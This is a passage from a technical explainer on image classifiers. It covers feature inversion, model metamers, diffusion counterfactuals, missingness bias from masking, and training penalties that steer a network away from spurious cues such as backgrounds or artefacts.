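The equations for small changes explain only part of this result. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear formula at the source image and searched with that, the features covered at most a fifth of the distance to the guide. The full search got much further because it crossed into other linear regions, largely changing which paths through the network were in use. Of the final features that were on for either the source or the altered image, only about 12% were on for both. The same overlap for units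 in the first layer was 78%.

The altered images were also specific to the network used to make them. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The search sometimes failed, for example on some hand-drawn digits and on a version of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) studies adversarial images aimed at a target class. It compares their features in the last convolutional layer with those of real photographs, and finds that the great majority have moved close to the target class. It concludes that such features do not robustly encode visual concepts.

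### Rebuilding a picture from its features

If changing an image to fit a set of features loses the meaning, perhaps one could start from the features and ask which picture they describe. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried this on a close relative of Caffenet. They recorded the features $z_0$ of a photograph at some layer, started from random noise and used gradient descent to minimise

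$$\frac{\lVert \varphi(x) - z_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert z_0 \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where φ stands for all the layers up to the chosen one. The first term measures the mismatch in features. The second is an *image prior*, a penalty on pictures that don't look natural. Theirs was simple: it penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures, and kept the colour values within a normal range.

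The search recovered more or less the original photograph from the early layers, and a faithful but increasingly fuzzy picture from the later convolutional layers. The fully connected layers near the end gave a jumble of parts similar to those in the original. Different starting noise also gave different pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five reconstructions from the same 1,000 logits, and the network responds to all five in practically the same way. In some reconstructions of a flamingo, the bird or its parts appeared several times, at different places and sizes.

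Very many pictures therefore share a given set of features, and the prior strongly influences which one is recovered. Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker improved the match. The average error fell from 8.5% to 5.3% of the typical distance between two photographs for the logits, and from 15.5% to 10.5% for the final features. But lowering the penalty considerably produced pictures that barely resembled anything natural. Matching the features more closely conflicted with producing a recognisable picture, and the features alone were not enough to produce one.

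Features hold enough information to rebuild a photograph, even though adding invisible noise to the photograph can turn its features into those of another. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that both are possible because the noise has a fine, structured pattern that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), repeats this explanation and suggests that forcing the features to vary more regularly with the image might avoid the problem. If the explanation is right, the features are quite informative about photographs, and the search for an image with chosen features goes wrong because nothing confines it to photographs.

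### What people see when only the features match

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues left the prior out on purpose and tested the resulting images on people. In the study of human vision, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same features as a natural image at some layer of a network.

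They started with 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each photograph and each chosen layer, they began with noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels to match the photograph's features at that layer. The noise left many ReLUs off, so features could again get stuck at zero, and they computed the gradients at the matched layer as if every ReLU were on. They kept an image only if its features matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired images did and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

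| Where the features match | What the image looks like | How well people recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | close to the original photograph | fully, for most networks |
| Later layers | less and less like the photograph | declining from layer to layer |
| Last layers | often like noise | near chance |

All five standard networks in the main experiment showed this decline, as did five others trained on larger datasets. Participants classified the natural photographs correctly at least about 89% of the time. For the last layers, their wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so they probably did not pick up even a vague hint of the right category. The networks still recognised the images as well as they recognised the photographs.

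Other networks also generally failed to recognise the metamers from ResNet-50's late layers. If the noise-like images contained a subtle trace of a bear that people miss, we might expect a second network trained on the same photographs to detect it. The match therefore seems to depend mostly on peculiarities of ResNet-50's weights.

Feather and colleagues also added the smoothness penalty of Mahendran and Vedaldi. It made the images easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs, and tended to worsen the match. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were more recognisable, but still less so than natural images.

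A search that starts from noise and has no prior will probably stop at a noisy image, and Feather and colleagues say that it may not sample the metamers evenly. Recognisable images with the right features do exist, since the original photograph is one. The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility of finding a picture with both the chosen features and the intended content, but it shows that specifying even thousands of features at once is not enough to get one.

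### Moving a face towards old age

Some edits to an image change its features in a way that a person can recognise. In *Deep Manifold Traversal*, Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues (2015) made faces in photographs look older by first working out the change in feature space and then converting it into pixels.

They took 2,000 young and 2,000 old faces from a public collection and computed features for all of them with a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet. To decide where the features z of a new face should go, they used a score for how young it looks:

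$$f(z) = \text{average similarity of } z \text{ to the young faces} - \text{average similarity of } z \text{ to the old faces}$$

The method minimises f plus a penalty on the size of the change, so the face moves towards the old faces without becoming a typical one. It also restricts the new features to combinations of real faces' features. Gradient descent on the pixels then finds a picture that fits the new features, using the same kind of smoothness penalty as before.

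The faces gained wrinkles, grey hair and bags under the eyes, while clothes and backgrounds stayed much the same. Gardner and colleagues then compared these pictures with adversarial ones. They trained a classifier to recognise old faces from the network's features, then altered the same photographs by both methods until the classifier was equally sure that each version showed an old person. The people in the adversarial pictures hadn't visibly aged, so the classifier's output alone couldn't show whether a face had been made to look older.

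The wrinkles came largely from the 4,000 example photographs, which limit the search to directions in which real faces differ. The choice of features also helped, because Gardner and colleagues used three convolutional layers rather than a short list of final features. These layers contain about 1.67 million numbers, nearly nine times as many as the input. That gives more equations than unknowns, so the count that left 148,480 free directions in ResNet-50 no longer applies. The layers also keep enough detail to rebuild a photograph. The smoothness penalty contributed too. Changing a face this way required all of these and 18 minutes of computing, while the doctor in the hospital makes the equivalent change by editing one entry in a table.

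The edit often changed more than Gardner and colleagues had asked for. When they moved faces towards blonde hair, the eyebrows and beards usually changed colour as well, which seems reasonable, but in three of the eight examples the eyes also turned blue. Blue eyes presumably go with blonde hair in the example photographs, and nothing in the method specified that only the hair should change. Concepts are *entangled* when they are mixed in one direction like this, so that moving one moves another. In another edit, which moved a view of a city towards night, the buildings turned bluish and lights came on in the windows, but the sky stayed as it was in daytime. Gardner and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise objects treats the sky as background and hardly represents it in its features.

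### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

More recent work uses a much stronger image prior, a *diffusion model*, to make the changes meaningful. This is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, so it contains a lot of information about what pictures look like. To edit a photograph, researchers add some noise to it and use the model to remove the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards another label. If this works, the result is a *visual counterfactual explanation*, a realistic picture close to the original that the classifier labels differently.

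The contribution of the image model is easiest to see in a method called ACE. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ACE as an ordinary adversarial search that uses a diffusion model to restrain the changes, which makes them more meaningful. Without the diffusion model, the same classifier and gradients would have produced noise.

The classifier and the image model can even pull in opposite directions. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, deal with this conflict explicitly. Their generator is a flow-matching model, which predicts at each step a direction v that leads from noise towards a natural picture. The classifier supplies a push u towards the wanted label. When u points partly against v, the method splits it into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and uses

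$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\,\big[\,u_{\perp} + (1-\beta)\,u_{\parallel}\,\big]$$

where β grows from 0 to 1 as the conflict gets worse and α limits the size of the push. So the method deliberately weakens what the classifier's gradient calls for wherever this would make the picture less natural. In the adversarial searches nothing did this.

CLEAR also confines the edit to a region. It finds this region with an *attribution map*, which scores each part of the image by its estimated contribution to the output. For smiles, it keeps the top 5% of pixels plus a small margin, and it copies the original photograph exactly outside the final region. *MaskDiME* (2026) similarly uses the classifier's gradients to build masks that keep the edit local.

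*CLEAR* compares several methods for adding or removing a smile in photographs of celebrities. DiME was the first to guide a diffusion model in this way, and RCSB restricts its edits to selected regions. The third column of the table shows the average number of face attributes that changed, as a measure of unwanted changes. The last column shows how far the changes depart from the way attributes naturally vary together. Lower values are better in both columns.

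| Method | Labels changed | Attributes changed | Departure from natural variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 1.22 | 3.22 |
| *MaskDiME* | 99.4% | 1.41 | 2.67 |
| *CLEAR* | 99.6% | 1.30 | 2.28 |

The share of labels changed is the least informative number in the table, since adversarial noise also changes nearly every label. Methods have improved on the other scores and on realism, where CLEAR does best of all those compared. An older method, DiVE, changed 7.41 attributes on the same task, so recent edits are far more selective, though the number hasn't reached zero. When CLEAR makes faces older or younger, it changes the label every time and 1.38 attributes on average.

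The last two columns also show a trade-off. RCSB changes the fewest attributes in the table and departs furthest from natural variation, while DiME changes the most and stays closest to it. Part of the cause is probably that facial attributes occur together. Someone who starts to smile also raises their cheeks, and older people often have grey hair. Either kind of edit can be a problem for control. Changing only one attribute may produce a face that hardly exists, and the classifier's features may behave oddly on it. Keeping the usual combinations means changing several attributes together, so you don't know which change affected the label.

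These edits also fall short of setting a chosen feature, because the person chooses only the label. Zeng and colleagues also apply CLEAR to a ResNet-50, turning cougars into cheetahs and sorrel horses into zebras. The classifier and the image model together determine what has to change in the picture. If someone used such a method to turn an Indigo Bunting into a Blue Grosbeak, it might enlarge the beak, add reddish wing bars or do both, and any of these would succeed if the label changed. Such methods are therefore better suited to finding out what a classifier responds to than to setting a particular feature. In *FiRe*, for instance, one of the test tasks is to remove a pacemaker that serves as a shortcut in chest X-rays.

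Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, come closer to letting a user specify the change. The user switches named concepts on or off while the generator produces the picture, and the system then adjusts the relevant regions as little as possible. They also avoid using a separate classifier that must work on noisy images, which they consider a fragile part of earlier methods. But the switches control the image generator, so a "heavy beak" switch, like repainting the beak by hand, would let a user choose what the picture shows but not which of the bird classifier's features change.

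## What happens when unwanted pixels are masked or replaced?

Adding a chosen feature to a picture is hard, but often a trainer only wants to remove one. If a classifier relies on the coloured squares in Tao and Shokri's bird photographs, removing the squares might be enough. The obvious way is to cover them with black or grey, but the cover is also part of the picture and can produce features of its own.

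### Erasing a pixel can create a feature

In the four-pixel network, the feature z detects a bright bar on pixel 2 or pixel 3. The image (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0) is a wide bright band that ends after pixel 3. Brightness falls by 0.9 after pixel 3 but doesn't rise from pixel 2 to pixel 3, so $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0 + 0.9 - 1) = 0$. Since $h_1$ is also zero, z = 0. Changing pixel 2 slightly in either direction leaves z at zero, so the input gradient at that pixel is zero and the feature seems not to depend on it.

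Now erase pixel 2 by setting it to zero. The image becomes (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0), and pixel 3 is suddenly a bright bar with a dark pixel on each side:

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.9 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.8$$

So z rises from 0 to 0.8. There was no bar in the picture until the erasure made one.

A masked pixel can be filled with values other than black. The table shows z for four ways of filling pixel 2, in this image and in a completely dark one.

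| Value put into pixel 2 | z in (0.9, ·, 0.9, 0) | z in (0, ·, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two neighbours | 0 | 0 |

Replacing pixel 2 with black creates a bar in the bright image, and replacing it with white creates one in the dark image, so neither colour is neutral. Averaging the neighbours works in both images, but only because the average equals the pixel's original value. If pixel 2 had held something unwanted, the average would have been a guess at what should replace it.

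### Mazes and crossword puzzles

The same thing happens in full-sized networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided each of 10,000 ImageNet test photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and tested a ResNet-50 as they blacked out more and more of the patches. The network increasingly chose a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the scattered black squares had made it resemble. Jain and colleagues call this effect *missingness bias*.

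The choice of patches made little difference. Covering the least relevant ones first still quickly changed the ResNet-50's answers. Once a quarter of the image was covered, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Covering the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring the patches did less harm, but a person could still roughly recognise the blurred objects, so blurring hadn't fully removed them. Some researchers now use several covers. For example, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds.

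These results may exaggerate the harm done by a single mask, because dozens of scattered squares look more like a crossword than one grey box over a timestamp does, and the bias was weaker for very large patches. But Jain and colleagues also tested a case closer to a single mask. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects a ResNet-50 still predicted. Its list of other objects changed more than that of a *vision transformer*, a different kind of network that let them remove the people's patches from its input altogether.

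A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token. A convolutional filter, in contrast, slides across a complete grid and needs a value at every position. With tokens left out, the transformer kept most of its original answers even when much of the image was gone. When its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one (sea slug instead of flatworm, for example). Some of this advantage comes from the architecture itself, since the transformer also did better than the ResNet-50 when both received black patches. Leaving out a token removes everything in its patch, so if a patch contains half a beak and some leaves, one can't remove the leaves without also removing that part of the beak.

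Missingness bias also makes it harder to decide what to mask. LIME, a popular method for making attribution maps, covers random combinations of regions and records how the output changes. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight covering colours. For the ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important with one colour agreed with those for another barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

### Covering pixels does not remove their information

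A network that was not trained on masked images may fail on them because information is missing or because they look unlike its training images. To separate the two causes, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new networks on masked images, a procedure they call remove-and-retrain. In the simplest version, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour.

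| ResNet-50 | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal images | Normal | 76.68% |
| Trained on normal images | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained on images with 90% replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore came from how strange the pictures were. The information needed to classify them was largely still there, since neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same content and a tenth of the pixels is enough. This redundancy helps robustness but makes a cue harder to remove, because a mask that leaves gaps may leave most of the cue in place.

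A solid mask destroys far more information than scattered masked pixels covering the same total area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared random pixels with a single random rectangle on CUB-200, the bird dataset that also supplied the buntings and grosbeaks. With half of each image removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, they reached 62% and 5%. A trainer who wants to remove a cue should probably cover it completely, with a margin, although this also destroys any useful detail underneath.

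Instead of choosing the pixels by hand, researchers can use an attribution map. Hooker and colleagues used remove-and-retrain to test three common kinds of map, including plain input gradients. Removing the pixels that these maps ranked highest lowered the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better. But Song and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scores. Blurring a map improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network, presumably because blurred maps produce more solid masks.

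### Swapping the background

Instead of a flat colour, one can replace unwanted pixels with other real pixels. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet gave these results:

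| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

The middle row shows how much of the drop occurs without a misleading background. Of the 19.9 percentage points lost between the first and last rows, 13.9 are lost even when a fish still has a fish's background. That part includes the effect of rough edges and other damage from cutting and pasting. Only the remaining 6.0 points measure the effect of giving the background the wrong class, so attributing the whole drop to misleading backgrounds would overstate their effect more than threefold.

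The most misleading backgrounds can still change a classifier's answer. Xiao and colleagues searched for such backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a classifier answer with the background's class. That classifier was trained only on the nine classes, and such classifiers relied on backgrounds more than those trained on all of ImageNet.

A more realistic way to fill a hole is *inpainting*, in which a program continues the surrounding picture across it. Xiao and colleagues deliberately avoided programs that learn to do this from data. Such a program might learn that the best way to complete a damaged flower is to add an insect, which would put back the very association that the experiment was meant to remove. Simpler inpainting has limits as well. Srinivasan and Seemakurthy (2024), in *Autoencoder Based Approach for the Mitigation of Spurious Correlations*, painted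 over patches of sunlight that a detector mistook for heads of wheat. Adding the detections from the repaired pictures to the original ones raised average accuracy only from 0.581 to 0.584, and the repairs left small breaks where the brightness changed sharply. (The task was finding objects rather than classifying whole images, and they didn't retrain the detector on the repaired pictures.)

### Cues that nobody can outline

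All of these methods rely on the unwanted cue being confined to a region that a person can mark. Examples of such a *localised cue* are a timestamp and the red square on a grosbeak photograph. An *unlocalised cue* is spread over the whole image, including the object itself. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, make this distinction for medical images. Rulers and sticking plasters next to a skin lesion are localised, while slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners are not.

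Suppose one hospital's scanner adds 10 levels of red to every pixel, and that hospital sees more of the serious cases. A mask over 90% of a 224 × 224 image still leaves 5,018 pixels with the extra red. A larger mask leaves fewer pixels that carry this cue, but only a mask over the whole image, including the lesion, removes it completely.

Changing every pixel at once can work better than masking. If the extra red is exactly 10 levels everywhere, a technician can subtract it, and converting the images to greyscale removes any colour cast. But greyscale also removes the colours that belong to the disease. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured the loss. A ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on everyday photographs after conversion to greyscale, while accuracy fell substantially on most of the medical datasets they tried. (The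 exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were grey to begin with.)

Even a cue with a clear outline may overlap the object, and Pahde and colleagues point out that covering such an artefact can also remove important information. For example, a mask over a ruler that lies across the edge of a mole also hides part of that edge. Editing pixels also can't separate a lesion's colour from the patient's skin tone, and the network may mix the two in its features as well. This is one reason some researchers correct unlocalised cues inside the network instead.

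### Texture against shape

Texture is a particularly awkward unlocalised cue, because an object's surface fills its outline. In the best-known experiment on it, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a technique called style transfer to repaint one picture with the surface of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three answers. People usually go by the shape in such pictures. From many of these *cue-conflict* images, researchers calculate a network's *shape bias*:

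$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}$$

Later work has cast doubt on what this number measures. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies more of the picture than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. Burgert and colleagues note that the transferred "texture" also contains colours and fragments of outline.

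Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found many of the images hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from their full list of labels, they named the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%, so roughly three quarters of their answers matched neither. The shape-bias formula leaves those answers out. As Kim and colleagues note, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

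Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They smoothed images to reduce texture, or cut them into a grid and shuffled the squares to break up shape. They then measured how much of the original accuracy remained on 800 images in 16 categories.

| What the change disrupts | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
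| Texture (smoothing) | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Overall shape (3 × 3 squares) | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 squares) | 28% | 62% | 76% |

On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and less on texture than the elephant-skinned cat suggests. But by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a typical smoothing setting left about half of the texture and removed a fifth of the shape information, while shuffling adds straight edges that weren't in the photograph. Missingness bias may therefore also explain some of the drop to 28%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that it's impossible to remove one cue completely while preserving the others.

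Researchers still dispute which cue convolutional networks prefer, and the answer evidently depends on how the networks were trained. These studies largely agree, however, that changing the pixels enough to weaken texture also changes other cues, and this result matters more for guiding a classifier.

### When replacing pixels works

Masking works much better when applied to the training data than to a finished classifier's input. During training, a network can't improve its answers by using a region whose content varies at random with respect to the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Its accuracy on such pictures was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the original photographs. Given backgrounds alone, it was right only about 15% of the time, close to the 11% expected from guessing. When Jain and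 colleagues blacked out half the patches during training, the ResNet-50 became much less likely to change its answer because of a black patch.

This can even work for a cue without an outline, if someone can vary it across whole images. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues repainted ImageNet in many styles so that texture no longer indicated the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result relied on shape instead. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports another way to make networks rely more on shape, modelled on how human vision develops. Neither approach needs anyone to draw boxes, but both need a procedure designed for the particular cue, and it is easier to write a program that varies texture than one that varies everything about a beak except its size.

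A mask must not itself reveal the label. Suppose a trainer greys out a hospital's metal token in its X-rays. Every scan from that hospital now has a grey patch in the corner, which identifies the hospital as well as the token did. The trainer would have to put similar patches on the other hospitals' scans too. The coloured squares on the birds are easier to mask, since both species have one and the squares would look the same in grey. Even the size of a mask can hint at the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on cut-out objects against black, then tested it on photographs with the object covered by a box. It was right about 23% of the time, apparently because the size of the box helped it guess the object.

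Annotation can take a lot of work, because training images need masks before anyone can replace the right pixels. Xiao and colleagues used nine broad classes partly because too few ImageNet photographs came with bounding boxes to keep the standard classes. They cut out the objects automatically, but still had to remove bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Pahde and colleagues reduce this work by using the network's features to find images with a known artefact and to outline it, but a person still has to check the results, and only localised cues can be outlined.

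Retraining adds computing time. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train each ResNet-50, and a newly discovered shortcut may require another run. Xiao and colleagues' network also became less accurate on the original photographs, where the background had been a useful clue. Retraining from scratch also produces a new network, whose final features may differ from the old one's in ways unrelated to the mask.

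## Does penalising reliance on the wrong pixels change what the network uses?

In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed making classifiers "right for the right reasons" by penalising the output's sensitivity to unwanted pixels. Unlike covering those pixels, this leaves the picture unchanged, so the trainer doesn't have to choose what replaces them. But a network may keep the penalty low and still use the cue that the trainer wanted to remove.

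### The penalty, term by term

The full training objective of Ross and colleagues is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

where n runs over the training images, k over the classes, d over the input numbers and i over the network's weights θ. The first term is the usual loss on the labels. Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

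The middle term is new. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked input d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so an image without annotations adds nothing to this term. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge those of relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

The logarithm makes a considerable difference. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and s the difference between the two logits. Then

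$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

If the network is 99% sure of its answer, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so a penalty on the gradient of the probability would almost vanish, however strongly the logits depended on the marked pixels. The logarithmic version still works for the same image because its factor, (1 − 2p), has a size of 0.98. However, that factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the logarithmic penalty vanishes there.

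Training needs the derivative of the objective with respect to every weight. The middle term already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so the computer has to differentiate twice. Take a network with one pixel and the output $s = w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. While the ReLU is on, the input gradient is $w_1 w_2$, and the derivative of the penalty $(w_1 w_2)^2$ with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1 w_2^2$. In a deep network, the same calculation runs through every layer. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, point out that this calculation more than doubles the memory training needs.

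Someone also has to choose λ₁. Engineers usually choose such numbers by measuring accuracy on held-out images, but here the held-out images may contain the same shortcut, in which case a network that uses it will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. When they raised it much further, the network did no better than guessing.

### First experiments

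Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a small fully connected network with two hidden layers. In their 5 × 5 toy images, either of two rules gave the right class: whether the corner pixels matched, or whether the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant and applied the penalty, it learned the top-row rule. This took annotations on about 1,000 images, or 50 if every training batch included some of the annotated ones.

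They also added a grey square to one corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that network reached on ordinary MNIST.

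These results show that the penalty can change the network's behaviour as well as its gradients, but the conditions were very favourable. The annotation covered the grey square exactly, and the square's shade appeared nowhere else in the picture. The network also had separate weights for every pixel, so it could shrink the weights on the corners and keep the rest. A convolutional layer cannot do this because it uses the same filters across the whole picture.

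### The Grad-CAM variant

Many later penalties use Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse attribution map from one of the network's last feature maps. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, apply it to chest X-rays in which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. Let $F_d(i,j)$ be the value of feature map d at position (i, j) of an h × w grid, and let $s_c$ be the logit of abnormality c. The Grad-CAM map is

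$$\gamma_d = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F_d(i,j)}, \qquad C(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d \gamma_d\,F_d(i,j)\Big)$$

They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the values of at least 0.5, which they call G. With M equal to 1 inside the boxes for that abnormality and 0 outside, the penalty is

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} G(i,j)\,M(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} G(i,j)}$$

If the remaining values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first two lie inside a box, then ℓ = 1 − 1.8/3.0 = 0.4. Training adds α times this penalty, averaged over images and abnormalities, to the loss on the labels. The penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box, which usually includes some healthy tissue.

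ResNet-50 averages its last feature map over 49 positions before the linear head, so the gradient $\partial s_c/\partial F_d(i,j)$ is $w_{c,d}/49$ at every position. Before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU, the 49 values in its map add up to exactly $s_c - b_c$, the logit minus its bias. Grad-CAM therefore correctly shows how much each position in the last feature map contributes here, but it doesn't show which pixels those features came from.

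### Where guidance has helped

Rieger and colleagues worked with photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the harmless lesions, and none of the cancerous ones, had a colourful patch beside them. To train the network to ignore the patches, they used *contextual decomposition* instead of gradients. This method carries two quantities through each layer, one for the contribution of the marked pixels and one for everything else. The two add up to the logits at the end, and the penalty applies to the marked pixels' part. This requires no second differentiation and covers the effect of the whole patch rather than a very slight change to it. However, each type of layer needs its own rule for splitting the result, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this may rule out some network designs.

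The table gives results for test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random cancerous lesion above a random harmless one. F1 combines the share of cancers that the network detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All images, labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Images with patches left out, labels only | 0.88 | 0.59 |
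| All images, input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All images, contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The new penalty did best, but leaving out the images with patches gave at least half the gain. The input-gradient penalty made results worse, though the comparison is probably a bit unfair to it, because limited memory forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings.

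Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several penalties on everyday photographs, using bounding boxes as masks. The one they recommend most rewards a large share of positive attribution inside the box. With boxes on just 25 images, 1% of one training set, this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly mattered. (These figures come from B-cos networks, a special design intended to make attributions more exact.)

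Some networks improved in both attribution and accuracy, but more often one improved while the other got worse. Rao and colleagues suggest that this happened because the test photographs had the same kinds of backgrounds as the training photographs, so a network that ignored the background lost useful information.

They therefore also used a dataset in which every landbird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The answers did change, but 56.1% on a choice between two classes means that the background still misled the network very often.

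### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the cue

Because input gradients describe only very slight changes, a penalty on them can miss a cue entirely. Suppose that x is the colour of the square in Tao and Shokri's bird photographs, with x = 0 for green (bunting) and x = 1 for red (grosbeak), and that a network computes

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1.5)$$

For green squares both ReLUs are off, so g = 0 and its slope is 0. For red squares both are on, so g = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the slope is 2 − 2 = 0. The penalty is zero on every training image, even though g separates the species by the colour of the square alone. This is because g rises only between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, where there are no training images. Similarly, pixel 2 in the four-pixel network had no gradient, but erasing it created a bar.

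The penalty allows such a function, but training may not find it. It evidently didn't in the MNIST experiment, where the squares had ten shades and the network would have needed a staircase with nine steps. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are only first-order approximations and can be zero far from the decision boundary. *Right for Better Reasons*, a later paper on the same problem, also objects that input gradients only approximate that boundary.

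A more serious difficulty arises when the same information appears in more than one place. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are equal in every image, and a model computes the score

$$s = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2 = (a+b)\,x_1$$

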